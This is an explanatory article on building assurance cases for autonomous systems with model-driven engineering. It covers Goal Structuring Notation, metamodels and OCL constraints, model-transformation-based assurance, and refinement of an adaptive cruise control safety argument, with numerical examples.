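# Building assurance arguments for autonomous systems with model-driven engineering and model transformations

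## Assurance cases, system models and model transformations

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The argument always concerns a particular use in a particular environment, so a case for a shuttle bus on a closed campus does not cover the same bus on a motorway. In model-driven engineering, engineers describe a system's design in precise models, and programs check those models and generate other models, documents or code from them.

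Research that combines assurance cases with model-driven engineering treats the assurance case as another artefact that programs can generate from the design. Programs derive its claims and part of its evidence from the models that engineers already use, and can update them after a change. This approach is attractive for autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles, drones and robots, because they are complex and change often. It is also harder to apply to them, because they meet situations that no designer foresaw and often contain software that learned its behaviour from data.

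*Assurance via model transformations and their hierarchical refinement* (Diskin, Maibaum et al., 2018) describes how the manufacturer usually writes the assurance case and a certifying body assesses it. The assessor may be an independent agency or a group of experts inside the company who took no part in writing the case. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly et al., 2019) notes that safety case review is a key part of regulation in the nuclear, defence, aviation and railway industries.

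Road vehicles followed on 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation is built around a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal overview of the drafts, explains that the manufacturer must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type approval authority or a designated assessor, depending on the country, then reviews the case. According to a session record published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict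 pass/fail tests. Much therefore depends on whether an assessor can follow and challenge the argument.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

A claim is a statement in an assurance case that is either true or false and needs support. Evidence is a test result, proof, analysis or review record that supports a claim directly. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of assurance cases, lists a third component, the argument that links the evidence to the claim.

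The most widely used way of drawing all this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain maintains. Suppose a company builds a driverless shuttle. Its safety case might begin with these five elements:

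- Goal G1: "The shuttle is acceptably safe to operate on its route."
- Strategy S1: "Argument over all hazards."
- Goal G2: "The design sufficiently mitigates Hazard H1, failure to brake for a pedestrian."
- Goal G3: "The design sufficiently mitigates Hazard H2, hard braking without cause in traffic."
- Solution Sn1: "Fault tree for Hazard H1."

Goals hold the claims. The strategy explains how the two lower goals support the top one, and the solution refers to an item of evidence, here a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to H1. Arrows run from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and G3, and from G2 to Sn1. With these arrows, the author asserts that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1, and that the fault tree is enough to establish G2. G3 has nothing under it yet, so the author marks it with a hollow diamond, the sign for an undeveloped goal. The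 arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

Three further elements record background information. A context sets the scope of a claim or strategy, for instance by referring to the list of hazards that S1 covers. A justification gives the reason for a choice. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. S1 needs the assumption that the team has identified every credible hazard. If the team missed one, G1 may be false even though every claim below it has evidence. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument but does not establish its truth, and it recommends that reviewers look for counter-arguments.

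A single claim can rest on very different kinds of evidence. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives a small example whose top claim is that whenever a state-machine model reaches an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. Three subgoals support this claim. One rests on the output of a model checker, a program that examines a model's possible behaviours, and the other two rest on expert opinion.

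### Why hand-written cases cause trouble

Real cases are much larger than the shuttle fragment. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary safety case for surveillance on airport surfaces that runs to 200 pages, with more to come. People usually write such documents by hand, which is expensive and prone to error. It is unclear how many of them use GSN. Wei and colleagues, who count themselves among the originators of GSN, call graphical notations the most popular approach in practice, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues find that industry typically uses free text because it doesn't require learning a notation. Free text contains ambiguous sentences, and its many cross-references interrupt the argument. Diagrams are easier to follow, but people still have to check them by eye, and researchers at McMaster University found errors even in the GSN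 standard's own example.

A case also refers to artefacts that change. In the shuttle's argument, Sn1 points to a fault tree for a particular braking system. If the company switches to another supplier's brake controller, the argument will concern a vehicle the company no longer builds, but nothing in the diagram will show this. Sn1 will still be labelled "Fault tree for Hazard H1", and the arrows will still obey the rules of GSN, which don't require the argument to match the current design.

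ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires the safety case to reflect the effects of system changes. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that this creates extra work for teams that release software in short cycles. Copying new results into the argument by hand also risks inconsistency and transcription errors, according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025).

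Teams have often written safety cases as a final step of development, and they sometimes use GSN to document decisions they have already made, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) observes. An argument written this late can hardly influence the design. To keep the argument and the design consistent from the start, the argument has to refer to the design in a form that a program can follow.

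### Models, metamodels and constraints

In model-driven engineering a model is structured data about a system that a program can read, such as a component diagram, a state machine or a table of hazards. A metamodel defines which elements, links and constraints a valid model may have. An instance is a concrete model whose elements each take their type from the metamodel. Engineers usually draw a metamodel as a class diagram, with boxes for the types of element and lines for the permitted links. A very small one for the shuttle's hazard log, the list of known hazards, could look like this:

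```
+------------+   level    1  +---------------+
|   Hazard   |-------------->|  SafetyLevel  |
|  id: text  |               |  rank: 1..4   |
+------------+               +---------------+
```

The "1" next to SafetyLevel means that every hazard must have exactly one safety level, which ranks how rigorously the company must treat that hazard. A log in which H1 has level 4 and H2 has level 2 is a valid instance. If an analyst adds H3 without a level, or two analysts disagree and H3 ends up with two, the log no longer conforms to the metamodel, and a program can report the fault immediately.

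A condition of this kind is a constraint. Engineers often write constraints in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), a textual companion to class diagrams, where the rule about levels reads:

```
context Hazard inv: self.level->size() = 1
```

OCL can also express conditions that boxes and lines cannot show, for example that no two hazards in the log share an identifier:

```
context Hazard inv: Hazard.allInstances()->isUnique(h | h.id)
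```

A program can test either condition on a log of any length. It can find a missing level, but the analyst must still judge whether level 4 is the right one for H1.

The argument can also be a model. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) includes a class diagram of GSN. A tool that uses a GSN metamodel can reject invalid diagrams, such as one that attaches a solution directly to a strategy. For years, tool makers each wrote their own GSN metamodel, and Wei and colleagues warn that a case from one tool may not open properly in another. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium for software standards, therefore issued a common data format, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). The group's page for the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the formal version, and a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026.

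SACM stores the argument together with descriptions of the artefacts behind it and the terms it uses. A GSN solution describes its evidence in ordinary language, and the notation has no built-in link to the evidence file. In SACM, the author can add that link. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a claim mentions a hazard H1, and the term "H1" holds the location of the hazard log and an OCL query that retrieves that hazard from it.

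However, the standard does not specify how to write such references, which Wei and colleagues call an open question. Two tools that support SACM may therefore be unable to follow each other's links. Many practitioners also know GSN better than SACM, so *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses SACM for the underlying model and shows the results in GSN.

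### Model transformations and traceability links

A model transformation is a defined procedure that takes models of one kind and produces models of another. A useful transformation for the shuttle would turn the hazard log into part of the argument. Its main rule might create a goal for each hazard in the log, claiming that the design sufficiently mitigates that hazard, and place the goal under strategy S1. The transformation would produce goals G2 and G3 from a log containing hazards H1 and H2. If an analyst added H3 and ran the transformation again, it would create a third, undeveloped goal, and the safety team could see that this goal still needs evidence.

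Diskin and colleagues separate the definition of a transformation from its execution. The definition refers only to metamodels. If M₀ is the metamodel of hazard logs and M₁ the metamodel of GSN, the definition is a mapping

F : M₀ → M₁

that applies to any hazard log whatever. An execution applies F to one particular log, D₀, and yields one particular argument fragment:

D₁ = F^exe(D₀)

The definition of a model transformation and its execution can go wrong independently. If a rule in the definition skips hazards with the lowest safety level, every assurance case generated with it will have the same gap. If the rule is sound but the program that runs it drops a record, only that execution is wrong. An assessor who relies on a generated argument needs grounds for trusting both the definition and the execution.

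Neither kind of correctness makes the generated claims true. The transformation generates the claim that the design mitigates H3, but someone still has to produce the analysis or test that supports it. It also cannot create a goal for a hazard that is missing from the log, so the people who did the hazard analysis remain responsible for the assumption under S1.

A transformation can also record where each result came from as it runs. It does this by storing traceability links, each of which connects two artefacts, such as goal G2 and the entry for H1 in the log. Engineers can follow a link in either direction. If H1 changes, they can find the claims they have to review, and if a check on the argument fails, they can trace the failure back to the data responsible. Diskin and colleagues rely on such links to locate the source of a violation.

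### Refinement and contracts

Most claims about a whole vehicle are too broad to prove or test in one go. Refinement means replacing a description with a more detailed one that preserves every guarantee of the original. If the shuttle must stop within two seconds of a pedestrian appearing, its designers may refine this into detecting the pedestrian within half a second and coming to a full stop within another one and a half seconds. According to Winter in *Proving refinement transformations for deriving high-assurance software*, direct proofs about a finished implementation scale badly, and the hope is that proving each refinement step will be easier.

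A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. The shuttle's brake controller might assume that a warning arrives within half a second of the pedestrian's appearance, and guarantee a full stop within one and a half seconds of the warning. A supplier can then verify the brake controller in isolation, and the manufacturer only has to check that the detection system guarantees what the brake controller assumes.

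### What autonomy adds

Contracts work well when engineers can list in advance what a component will encounter, but for many autonomous systems they can't. Wei and colleagues discuss open adaptive systems, which connect to one another and adjust to changing surroundings while in use. They write that it is almost impossible to anticipate at design time what structure and abilities such a system will have or where it will operate. For example, a shuttle that joins a convoy behind another manufacturer's truck becomes part of a larger system for which nobody wrote a safety case.

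Wei and colleagues describe one remedy, a machine-readable certificate, much like a contract, that lists the services and guarantees each system offers and requires. Two vehicles could compare certificates before they cooperate. The researchers consider this insufficient because the certificate leaves out the reasoning behind each guarantee, and they would rather let one system inspect the other's assurance case during operation. They consider new hazard analysis on the road infeasible because it takes human effort that can't be automated.

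Adaptation also undermines evidence that was good at approval. A software update or a new route can invalidate a test result while the argument that cites it stays unchanged. The 2026 rules for automated driving address this by requiring manufacturers to monitor and report performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Those reports are of little use to a safety case unless a person or program can identify which claims they are relevant to.

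Learned components, such as neural networks, raise a different difficulty because their behaviour comes from training on data. Sivakumar and colleagues write that safety in conventional software relies on requirements that developers specified, whereas a learned component may rely on the examples chosen for its training set. If a neural network detects pedestrians for the shuttle, engineers can link the claim that it recognises a person in dark clothing at dusk only to training images and a very large number of numerical weights, not to a rule or state in the design. They also cannot refine the requirement step by step down to the network, because nobody has a precise description of what pedestrians look like. They can still put a contract around the network and prove that the rest of the controller behaves safely as long as the network satisfies it, as some verification methods do, but they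 need evidence from a source other than refinement that the network satisfies the contract.

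## Treating a safety claim as the output of a model transformation

In 2018 five researchers at McMaster University in Canada proposed restating a safety claim as a question about data. Diskin and colleagues start from the statement that a system S has an assured property P, which they write S ⊨ P. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and the full claim is that S satisfies P with acceptably high confidence when people use it as intended. They then rewrite it as

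f(D₀) ⊨ C

Here D₀ is the raw data about the system, such as a car's physical parameters. The function f takes D₀ and computes the assurance data, which are the facts that matter for the property. C is the set of constraints that those facts must satisfy. This approach is called model-transformation-based assurance (MTBA).

Suppose the shuttle from the previous section has to stop within two seconds of a pedestrian appearing. D₀ might contain its speed (5 metres per second), its braking deceleration (4 metres per second squared) and its detection time (0.4 seconds). The function f divides speed by deceleration to get a braking time of 1.25 seconds, adds the detection time and returns 1.65 seconds. C is the condition that this result does not exceed 2 seconds, so the shuttle passes. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the same f returns 2.4 seconds and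 the shuttle fails.

In MTBA, the transformation produces data and the claim is a condition on that data, whereas the hazard-log transformation in the previous section produced claims for an argument.

### The architecture

```
                     definition F
 M₀  system     ------------------->  M_A  assurance metamodel
     metamodel                             (includes constraints C)
  ^                                     ^
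  | conforms to                         | conforms to?  (final check)
  |                                     |
 D₀  raw data   ------------------->  f(D₀)  assurance data
                     execution f
```

As in the hazard-log example, the definition F refers only to metamodels, and an execution applies it to one system's data. Diskin and colleagues call F an assurance view because it presents the system in terms of one property. MTBA adds the final check, which compares the resulting assurance data with C.

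Because C belongs to the target metamodel, the safety question becomes whether the output of a transformation conforms to its metamodel, which is a routine question in model-driven engineering.

The final check is usually simple. For the shuttle, it means comparing 1.65 with 2. Most of the difficulty is in F. In real safety work, f also includes hazard analysis and risk assessment, so "transformation" here covers work by people as well as programs. The McMaster researchers propose splitting F into smaller and smaller transformations until each is simple enough to verify.

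Splitting F does not help if C is incomplete. *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (Diskin, Annable and colleagues, 2019), which three of the five researchers co-wrote, argues that nobody can reduce the safety of a complex system to a list of measurable attributes fixed in advance. A car can interact with other cars, pedestrians, weather and its driver in infinitely many ways, but any analysis covers only finitely many. A shuttle can therefore satisfy every constraint in C and still be unsafe. The constraints need justification from outside the formula, which MTBA assigns to a separate kind of assurance.

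### Inferential, procedural and computational assurance

In inferential assurance, engineers show that the system meets its requirement if the subsystems meet theirs, as with the shuttle's separate time limits for detection and braking. Where the mathematics is manageable, this argument can come close to a formal proof. Elsewhere, engineers supplement it with testing or model checking. This argument cannot establish that two seconds is the right limit, or that the team has thought of every requirement.

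Procedural assurance addresses those questions through disciplined procedures such as hazard analysis or, in security, threat analysis. It relies on observation, experiment and documented expert judgement, so it can provide confidence but not proof. Diskin and colleagues want experimental evidence behind every assumption, with "no loose ends", although they accept that this often means previous experience and expert opinion. This is stricter than GSN, which allows an author to deliberately leave an assumption unsupported.

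Computational assurance covers the lowest-level calculations. A team may derive the right formula and still get a wrong stopping time because of a bug in a mathematical library or a hardware fault. Testing the library and the computer gives grounds for trusting the calculation, but doesn't show whether the formula is right.

The three overlap, and the researchers regard the inferential and computational work as embedded in procedures because people have to organise and review it. In *A Model-Based Approach to Formal Assurance Cases*, a master's thesis from the same group, Annable (2020) concludes that a formal demonstration of safety is impossible. Even if engineers could prove they had followed a process perfectly, their reasons for expecting it to produce a safe system would rest on experience that nobody can formalise.

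### A worked example: financial advice

Diskin and colleagues use an example from outside engineering to show how much of an assurance case can be procedural. A consulting agency advises clients on how much money they need to keep up their standard of living for a given number of months without pay. To get a licence, the agency must convince a government regulator that clients who follow its advice are financially secure. The system is a client with bank accounts and expenses, and its environment includes the job and investment markets.

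The agency considers a client secure if

((assets − expenses) / assets) × 100% > safety margin

With the 50% margin that the researchers suggest as an example, expenses over the period must stay below half the client's assets. Suppose a client with $60,000 wants to be secure for twelve months. If the agency estimates spending at $2,000 a month, expenses come to $24,000 and the formula gives 60%, so the client passes. At $2,750 a month, expenses are $33,000 and the result is 45%, so the client fails.

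The arithmetic is simple, but expenses are hard to estimate because they depend partly on whether the client's risk type is cautious, medium or reckless, which a bank statement doesn't show. The agency interviews the client, gives them two questionnaires about financial behaviour, and asks an expert to evaluate the answers. If the expert wrongly classes a reckless client as cautious, the agency might use $2,000 where $2,750 was right. The formula would then return 60% without any error in the calculation, and the client would run short of money.

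No program can tell whether the expert judged the client correctly. It can check whether the evaluation followed the rules, provided that the metamodel describes the procedure as well as the money:

```
              uses                   basedOn
Evaluation ---------> Questionnaire ---------> Method
    |                                             ^
    |  doneBy                 trainedIn           |
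    +-----------> Expert -------------------------+
```

One rule is that the two questionnaires must rest on different methods, presumably so that a flaw in one method does not distort both. Another is that the expert must have training in every method behind the questionnaires. In OCL the two rules could read:

```
context Evaluation
inv: self.uses.basedOn->asSet()->size() = 2
inv: self.doneBy.trainedIn->includesAll(self.uses.basedOn)
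```

The expression `self.uses.basedOn` goes from an evaluation to its questionnaires and then to their methods. If both questionnaires are based on method A, the set of methods has one member and the evaluation breaks the first rule. If they are based on A and B but the expert has trained only in A and C, it breaks the second rule. Another constraint requires the resulting risk type to belong to the person who took the interview, which would catch a mix-up between two clients' files.

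These rules are open to question. A scale of five risk types, or several separate scores, might predict spending better than three types. Someone also has to justify the 50% margin. The agency could add constraints, for instance that at least 75% of a client's assets must be in low-risk funds, but it would then have to defend the 75% figure and the rating of each fund. No proof can show that the final set of constraints is complete. The agency can only point to an established procedure for choosing them, and that procedure would need its own metamodel and constraints.

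The researchers acknowledge that even this fairly simple procedure needs metamodels and constraints that are complex. A hazard analysis for a driverless vehicle involves many more people, documents and judgements than one client interview, so modelling it this way would be a large job in itself.

### Two objections to Goal Structuring Notation

MTBA's inventors credit its emphasis on hierarchy to GSN and a similar notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, but they object that users of these notations mix two kinds of decomposition. Engineers can divide a system into parts, such as the shuttle's braking function into a detector and a brake controller, or they can divide a claim into premises from which it follows. A GSN arrow may stand for either, so a diagram that only lists the parts of a system can look like a deduction. The claim that the shuttle stops in time does not follow from separate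 claims about the detector and the controller unless the detector's warning reaches the controller. MTBA pairs each division of the system with a step of inference.

Diskin and colleagues also object that GSN leaves the flow of data implicit. In the shuttle's argument, an arrow connects the fault tree Sn1 to goal G2, but no arrow shows that the fault tree's failure rates came from the brake supplier's data sheet. A reviewer who finds a mistake in that sheet can't tell from the diagram which evidence it affects. They allow that implicit data flow may be acceptable in design documents but consider it unacceptable in safety assurance.

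They describe both problems as common but don't count how many real cases have them. They also write that GSN has no accepted semantics, or agreed rule for what a diagram asserts, which later work supports only in part. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group issued the current standard in 2021, and it contains a normative section on the meaning of GSN structures. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* says a strategy is intended to mean that the parent goal should hold if every subgoal holds. However, in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) find that the semantics are still largely informal and that experts have to judge whether a goal needs all of its subgoals or just one, and how far a context applies.

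The complaint about data flow is accurate, since GSN has no symbol for it. Whether this is a defect depends on what one expects of GSN, which its maintainers present as a way to document arguments.

### What practitioners find difficult

To argue that MTBA would be useful, its inventors cited a study of people who work with safety cases. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed. These were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal certifying agency and two university researchers, with between six and 25 years of experience. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers used a follow-up survey to ask participants to rate each benefit and challenge from 1 to 5.

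Participants valued safety cases most for communication and for making teams think rigorously about safety, both with an average rating of 3.86. They also described seven types of challenge, all with average ratings above 3. The table lists them from most to least important, along with the McMaster group's response.

| Challenge | What practitioners described | What MTBA offers, according to its inventors |
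|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Large cases are hard to navigate and understand, especially as diagrams | A hierarchy of refinement steps that people can build and assess one at a time |
| Managing change | Software changes affect the case, and no effective mechanism handles this | Explicit data flow and traceability links |
| Special skills | Writing a convincing argument takes experience, and companies share few examples | Block diagrams, which engineers seem to find easier than logical formulas |
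| Complexity of the system | Systems interconnect, and experts from several disciplines must cooperate | Decomposition, with block diagrams as a common language |
| Uncertainty, trust and confidence | These are hard to capture in an argument | Partial help: mathematical models make them easier to manage |
| Too much flexibility | Manufacturers may overlook hazards or favour their own conclusions | Nothing radical, only a clearer structure in which to look for bias |
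| Incomplete information | Requirements, tests and traceability have gaps | Traceability and a more disciplined way of gathering data |

The group claims that MTBA would help substantially with five of the seven challenges. These claims are predictions based on its design, because no one, including the nine practitioners, had tried it. Diskin and colleagues say it is "premature" to judge how practical MTBA will be, and describe it as a mathematical model that has yet to become a method. Their two examples, the financial agency and a cruise control system, are deliberately simplified. They also misread the survey slightly, quoting the 3.86 for rigorous thinking as a score out of ten, which makes it look weaker than it was.

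Their prediction about scalability is plausible for the assessor, who could examine one step at a time, but less plausible for the people who have to build the metamodels. MTBA also conflicts with the advice of seven of the nine practitioners, who told Cheng and colleagues to start the safety case early and update it often, whereas the 2018 model checks a design only after it is finished. The McMaster researchers acknowledge this and name assurance during design as the most important subject for future work.

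MTBA helps only partly with confidence, which a later study suggests remains a problem. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, who mostly relied on review, checklists and a deliberate search for reasons to doubt the argument. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance on assessing confidence, while few mentioned a lack of tools. Because the interviews were about confidence, they provide little evidence of how much improved tools would help with size or change.

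MTBA also faced a technical obstacle because it depends on assembling a large transformation from small ones. Annable writes that model transformations are extremely difficult to compose even in simple cases, let alone with control loops. Vehicles have many such loops. For example, a car's speed affects its sensor readings, which in turn affect its speed. The 2018 paper includes a notation for control loops in block diagrams but leaves their mathematical treatment as model transformations to future work.

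## How the top claim is refined down to components

Diskin and colleagues use adaptive cruise control to show how a large transformation can be split into small ones. Such a system holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. The main safety claim is that the car always keeps enough distance to stop, even if the vehicle ahead stops abruptly. The researchers divide the system into components, give each one a requirement, and deduce the safety claim from those requirements.

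### The blocks and their requirements

```
        set speed, road and tyre data
                     |
                     v
            +------------------+
d -> Sensor 1 -- d* ->|        |
            |  ACC controller  |-- q --> Powertrain --> d, v
v -> Sensor 2 -- v* ->|        |
            +------------------+
   (the new d and v go back to the sensors)
```

Sensor 1 measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle, and Sensor 2 measures the car's speed v. An asterisk marks a measured or estimated value, so d* is Sensor 1's reading of d. The controller uses these readings, the set speed, and the road and tyre data to compute an electrical signal q, which causes the powertrain to accelerate or slow the car.

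The controller contains two control units. ECU1 computes a signal q₁ that would hold the set speed. ECU2 either passes q₁ on or overrides it with a braking signal, Q_br. Inside ECU2, a function called Fun1 estimates the braking distance and another called Fun2 decides whether to override. The safety requirements are as follows, with Δ as the safety margin:

| Block | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Controller | d ≥ d_brake, with some safety margin |
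| ECU2 | d ≥ d_brake + Δ |
| Fun1 | If the road and tyre data are accurate, d*_brake > d_brake |
| Fun2 | If d* ≥ d*_brake + Δ, then q = q₁; otherwise q = Q_br |
| Sensor 1 | d > d* (the reading is always too short) |
| Sensor 2 | v* > v (the reading is always too fast) |

If Fun2 passes q₁ on, the safety claim follows from a chain of inequalities:

d > d* ≥ d*_brake + Δ > d_brake + Δ

The first inequality is Sensor 1's requirement, the next is the condition Fun2 has just tested, and the last comes from Fun1. The chain also needs the assumption that a higher speed always gives a longer estimated braking distance, so too high a speed reading can only lengthen the estimate.

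### The deduction in numbers

Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and Sensor 2 reports 31. The obstacle is 90 metres away, but Sensor 1 reports 88. The brakes can slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, and the safety margin is 10 metres.

Braking distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The true value is 900/12 = 75 metres, but Fun1 uses the measured speed and gets 961/12, or about 80.1 metres. Fun2 therefore brakes if the distance reading is below 90.1 metres. The reading is 88, so it brakes, although the true distance of 90 metres exceeds the required 85.

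This is a false alarm, caused by sensor errors that are deliberately on the safe side. With the same errors, the car would brake unnecessarily at any true distance from 85 to about 92 metres. At 95 metres, Sensor 1 would report 93, Fun2 would pass q₁ on, and the chain would be 95 > 93 ≥ 90.1 > 85.

Real sensors err in both directions, so designers have to add this bias. If a radar is accurate to within one metre, they can subtract slightly more than a metre from every reading. A learned distance sensor comes with no such error bound, so they would need to establish one by other means.

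Fun1's requirement also applies only when the road data are accurate. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop. If the data still describe a dry road, Fun1 returns 80.1 metres without violating its requirement. The data come from outside the controller, so no block in the diagram guarantees their accuracy, and the safety case needs separate evidence for it.

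### The missing braking argument

The chain of inequalities covers only the case in which Fun2 passes q₁ on. Suppose another car cuts in 80 metres ahead and Sensor 1 reports 78. Both sensors err in the required direction, Fun1 overestimates the braking distance, and Fun2 correctly brakes. Every component meets its requirement, yet the distance of 80 metres is less than the 85 specified in ECU2's requirement. The component requirements therefore do not imply the safety claim as written.

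Diskin and colleagues call the deduction easy and explain that ECU2 prevents a collision by slowing the car. But this works only if the car slows quickly enough. To prove that it does, engineers need an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. A natural choice is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds the braking distance.

This invariant holds if the obstacle is stationary and the car applies its full braking force at once. The distance then shrinks at a rate of v. The braking distance, v²/(2B) for a deceleration of B, shrinks at the same rate because v falls by B every second. The difference between them stays constant, as the example with a true distance of 90 metres shows:

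| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Braking distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 90 m | 75 m | 15 m |
| 1 s | 24 m/s | 63 m | 48 m | 15 m |
| 2 s | 18 m/s | 42 m | 27 m | 15 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 15 m | 0 m | 15 m |

If the obstacle is a vehicle moving forward, the distance shrinks more slowly and the difference grows.

But brakes do not respond instantly. If they took half a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 15 metres before it began to slow. It would then need all of the remaining 75 metres to stop, and would come to rest just touching the obstacle. The argument therefore needs a requirement on how quickly and strongly the powertrain responds to Q_br, but the published deduction uses no requirement on the powertrain.

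ECU1's requirement has a related flaw. It requires the car to stay within a small margin of the set speed, which is impossible behind a slow lorry if ECU2 works correctly. ECU1 controls only q₁, and whether q₁ reaches the powertrain depends on ECU2. The requirement would make sense as a contract under which ECU1 holds the set speed as long as ECU2 does not override it.

### A machine-checked proof for a similar controller

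A proof for a closely related system supplies the missing argument. Vakili, Singh and colleagues verified a cruise control design that also works in stop-and-go traffic in *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used differential dynamic logic, which can describe both a program's steps and a vehicle's continuous motion, and checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera. Two of the researchers, Lawford and Wassyng, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

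Their abstract model repeats a simple cycle. The lead vehicle chooses any acceleration between full braking, −B, and a maximum, A. The car behind can do the same unless the gap is at or below a threshold, in which case it must brake fully. Both vehicles then move for up to ε seconds, the longest possible delay, before the cycle starts again. With v_h as the speed of the car behind and v_l as the speed of the lead vehicle, the threshold is

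(v_h² − v_l²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1) × (A/2 × ε² + ε × v_h)

The first term is the gap needed if both vehicles brake as hard as they can. The second adds distance for the delay, assuming the worst case, in which the car is still accelerating as hard as it can when the controller commands braking. If the car cannot accelerate, a delay of half a second at 30 metres per second adds 15 metres, as before. If it can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 6, the same delay adds 20.3 metres.

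KeYmaera proved that the vehicles never collide if they start in a controllable state. A state is controllable if the car is behind the lead vehicle, neither is reversing, and v_h² − v_l² is less than 2B times the gap. When the lead vehicle is stationary, this condition is the invariant from the braking example. The proof covers any number of cycles, so it includes the effect of braking on later sensor readings.

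The two designs require very different following distances. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, the first term of the threshold is zero and the car may follow at just over 20 metres. The 2018 requirement is 85 metres, even without an allowance for delay, because it covers a lead vehicle that stops instantly. Vakili and colleagues instead assume that the lead vehicle cannot brake harder than the car behind it. If the lead vehicle could brake at 8 metres per second squared and the car at only 6, the lead vehicle would stop in about 56 metres and the car in about 75, so the car would need almost 19 metres more than the formula allows. KeYmaera cannot check the assumption about the brakes, so an assessor would have to ask for evidence.

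The model builds on *Adaptive Cruise Control*, in which Loos, Platzer and Nistor verified a controller for cars that coordinate their movements. Vakili and colleagues point out that a car under that controller stays stationary once it has stopped, whatever the vehicle ahead does. They concede that the controller handles braking more realistically, since a car on a wet road may not achieve full braking force.

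Vakili and colleagues then refine their abstract model into a practical design. Outside the critical zone, the abstract model permits any acceleration between −B and A. The practical design chooses accelerations from this range using two modes, one that holds the driver's set speed and another that follows a slower vehicle at a comfortable distance. The design inherits the proof of safety as long as it still brakes fully at the same threshold. A manufacturer could later tune these modes for fuel economy without proving collision avoidance from scratch.

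Refinement also revealed a limit on the set speed. The car must detect a stationary obstacle early enough to brake comfortably, which the researchers define as braking at 30% of its maximum deceleration. With a sensor range of 150 metres and the same values for acceleration, braking and delay as above, their formula gives a maximum set speed of about 21 metres per second, or 77 km/h. The design also assumes that the driver steers safely and that a separate system detects faults.

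### Writing block diagrams as algebra

To refine diagrams systematically, engineers need precise rules for replacing one block with several. Diskin and colleagues therefore write diagrams as algebraic terms, using three operations:

- **Sequence**, A ; B, feeds the outputs of A into B.
- **Parallel composition**, A ⊗ B, places two blocks side by side.
- **Feedback**, Fbk_x(A), connects an output x of block A to an input x of the same block.

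Three small blocks handle the wiring. Id passes a signal on unchanged, Dup copies it, and Swap exchanges two signals. With Pwt as the powertrain, the whole car becomes

Car = Fbk_d(Fbk_v((Id ⊗ Id ⊗ Sensor1 ⊗ Sensor2) ; ACC ; Pwt ; (Dup ⊗ Dup) ; (Id ⊗ Swap ⊗ Id)))

The set speed and the road data pass through the two Id blocks while the sensors measure d and v. The controller turns these four signals into q, and the powertrain produces a new distance and speed. Dup copies both values and Swap puts the copies in order, so one pair leaves the system as output while the two feedback operations return the other pair to the sensors.

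The controller is itself a term, ACC = W(ECU1, ECU2), where W describes how the two units connect. Because the two sides are equal, engineers can replace ACC with its parts anywhere in the larger term. Each such replacement comes with a step of inference. If a system S consists of subsystems Sub₁ to Subₙ and has to meet a requirement R, the step is

(Sub₁ ⊨ R₁) ∧ … ∧ (Subₙ ⊨ Rₙ) ⇒ S ⊨ R

In each refinement step, if every subsystem meets its own requirement, the whole system meets its requirement R. The cruise control example has four of these steps, one each for the car, the powertrain, the controller and ECU2. Together they form a single implication that if the eight basic components meet their requirements, the car meets its own. A car with several top requirements needs a separate implication for each.

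The notation shows which implications engineers have to prove, but it doesn't prove them. The step for ECU2 fails because the braking argument is missing, and also because ECU2's requirement concerns the true distance d while ECU2 receives only the reading d*. Fun1 and Fun2 can't guarantee that the reading is shorter than the true distance, because Sensor 1 lies outside ECU2. The requirement has to include an assumption about the inputs, such as d > d*, and the step for the whole car must then show that Sensor 1 satisfies it.

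### When one model refines another

Diskin and colleagues add such assumptions when they recast each step as the refinement of a model transformation. A block's input metamodel constrains the data the block accepts, and its output metamodel constrains the data the block must produce. A block is correct if every valid input leads to a valid output.

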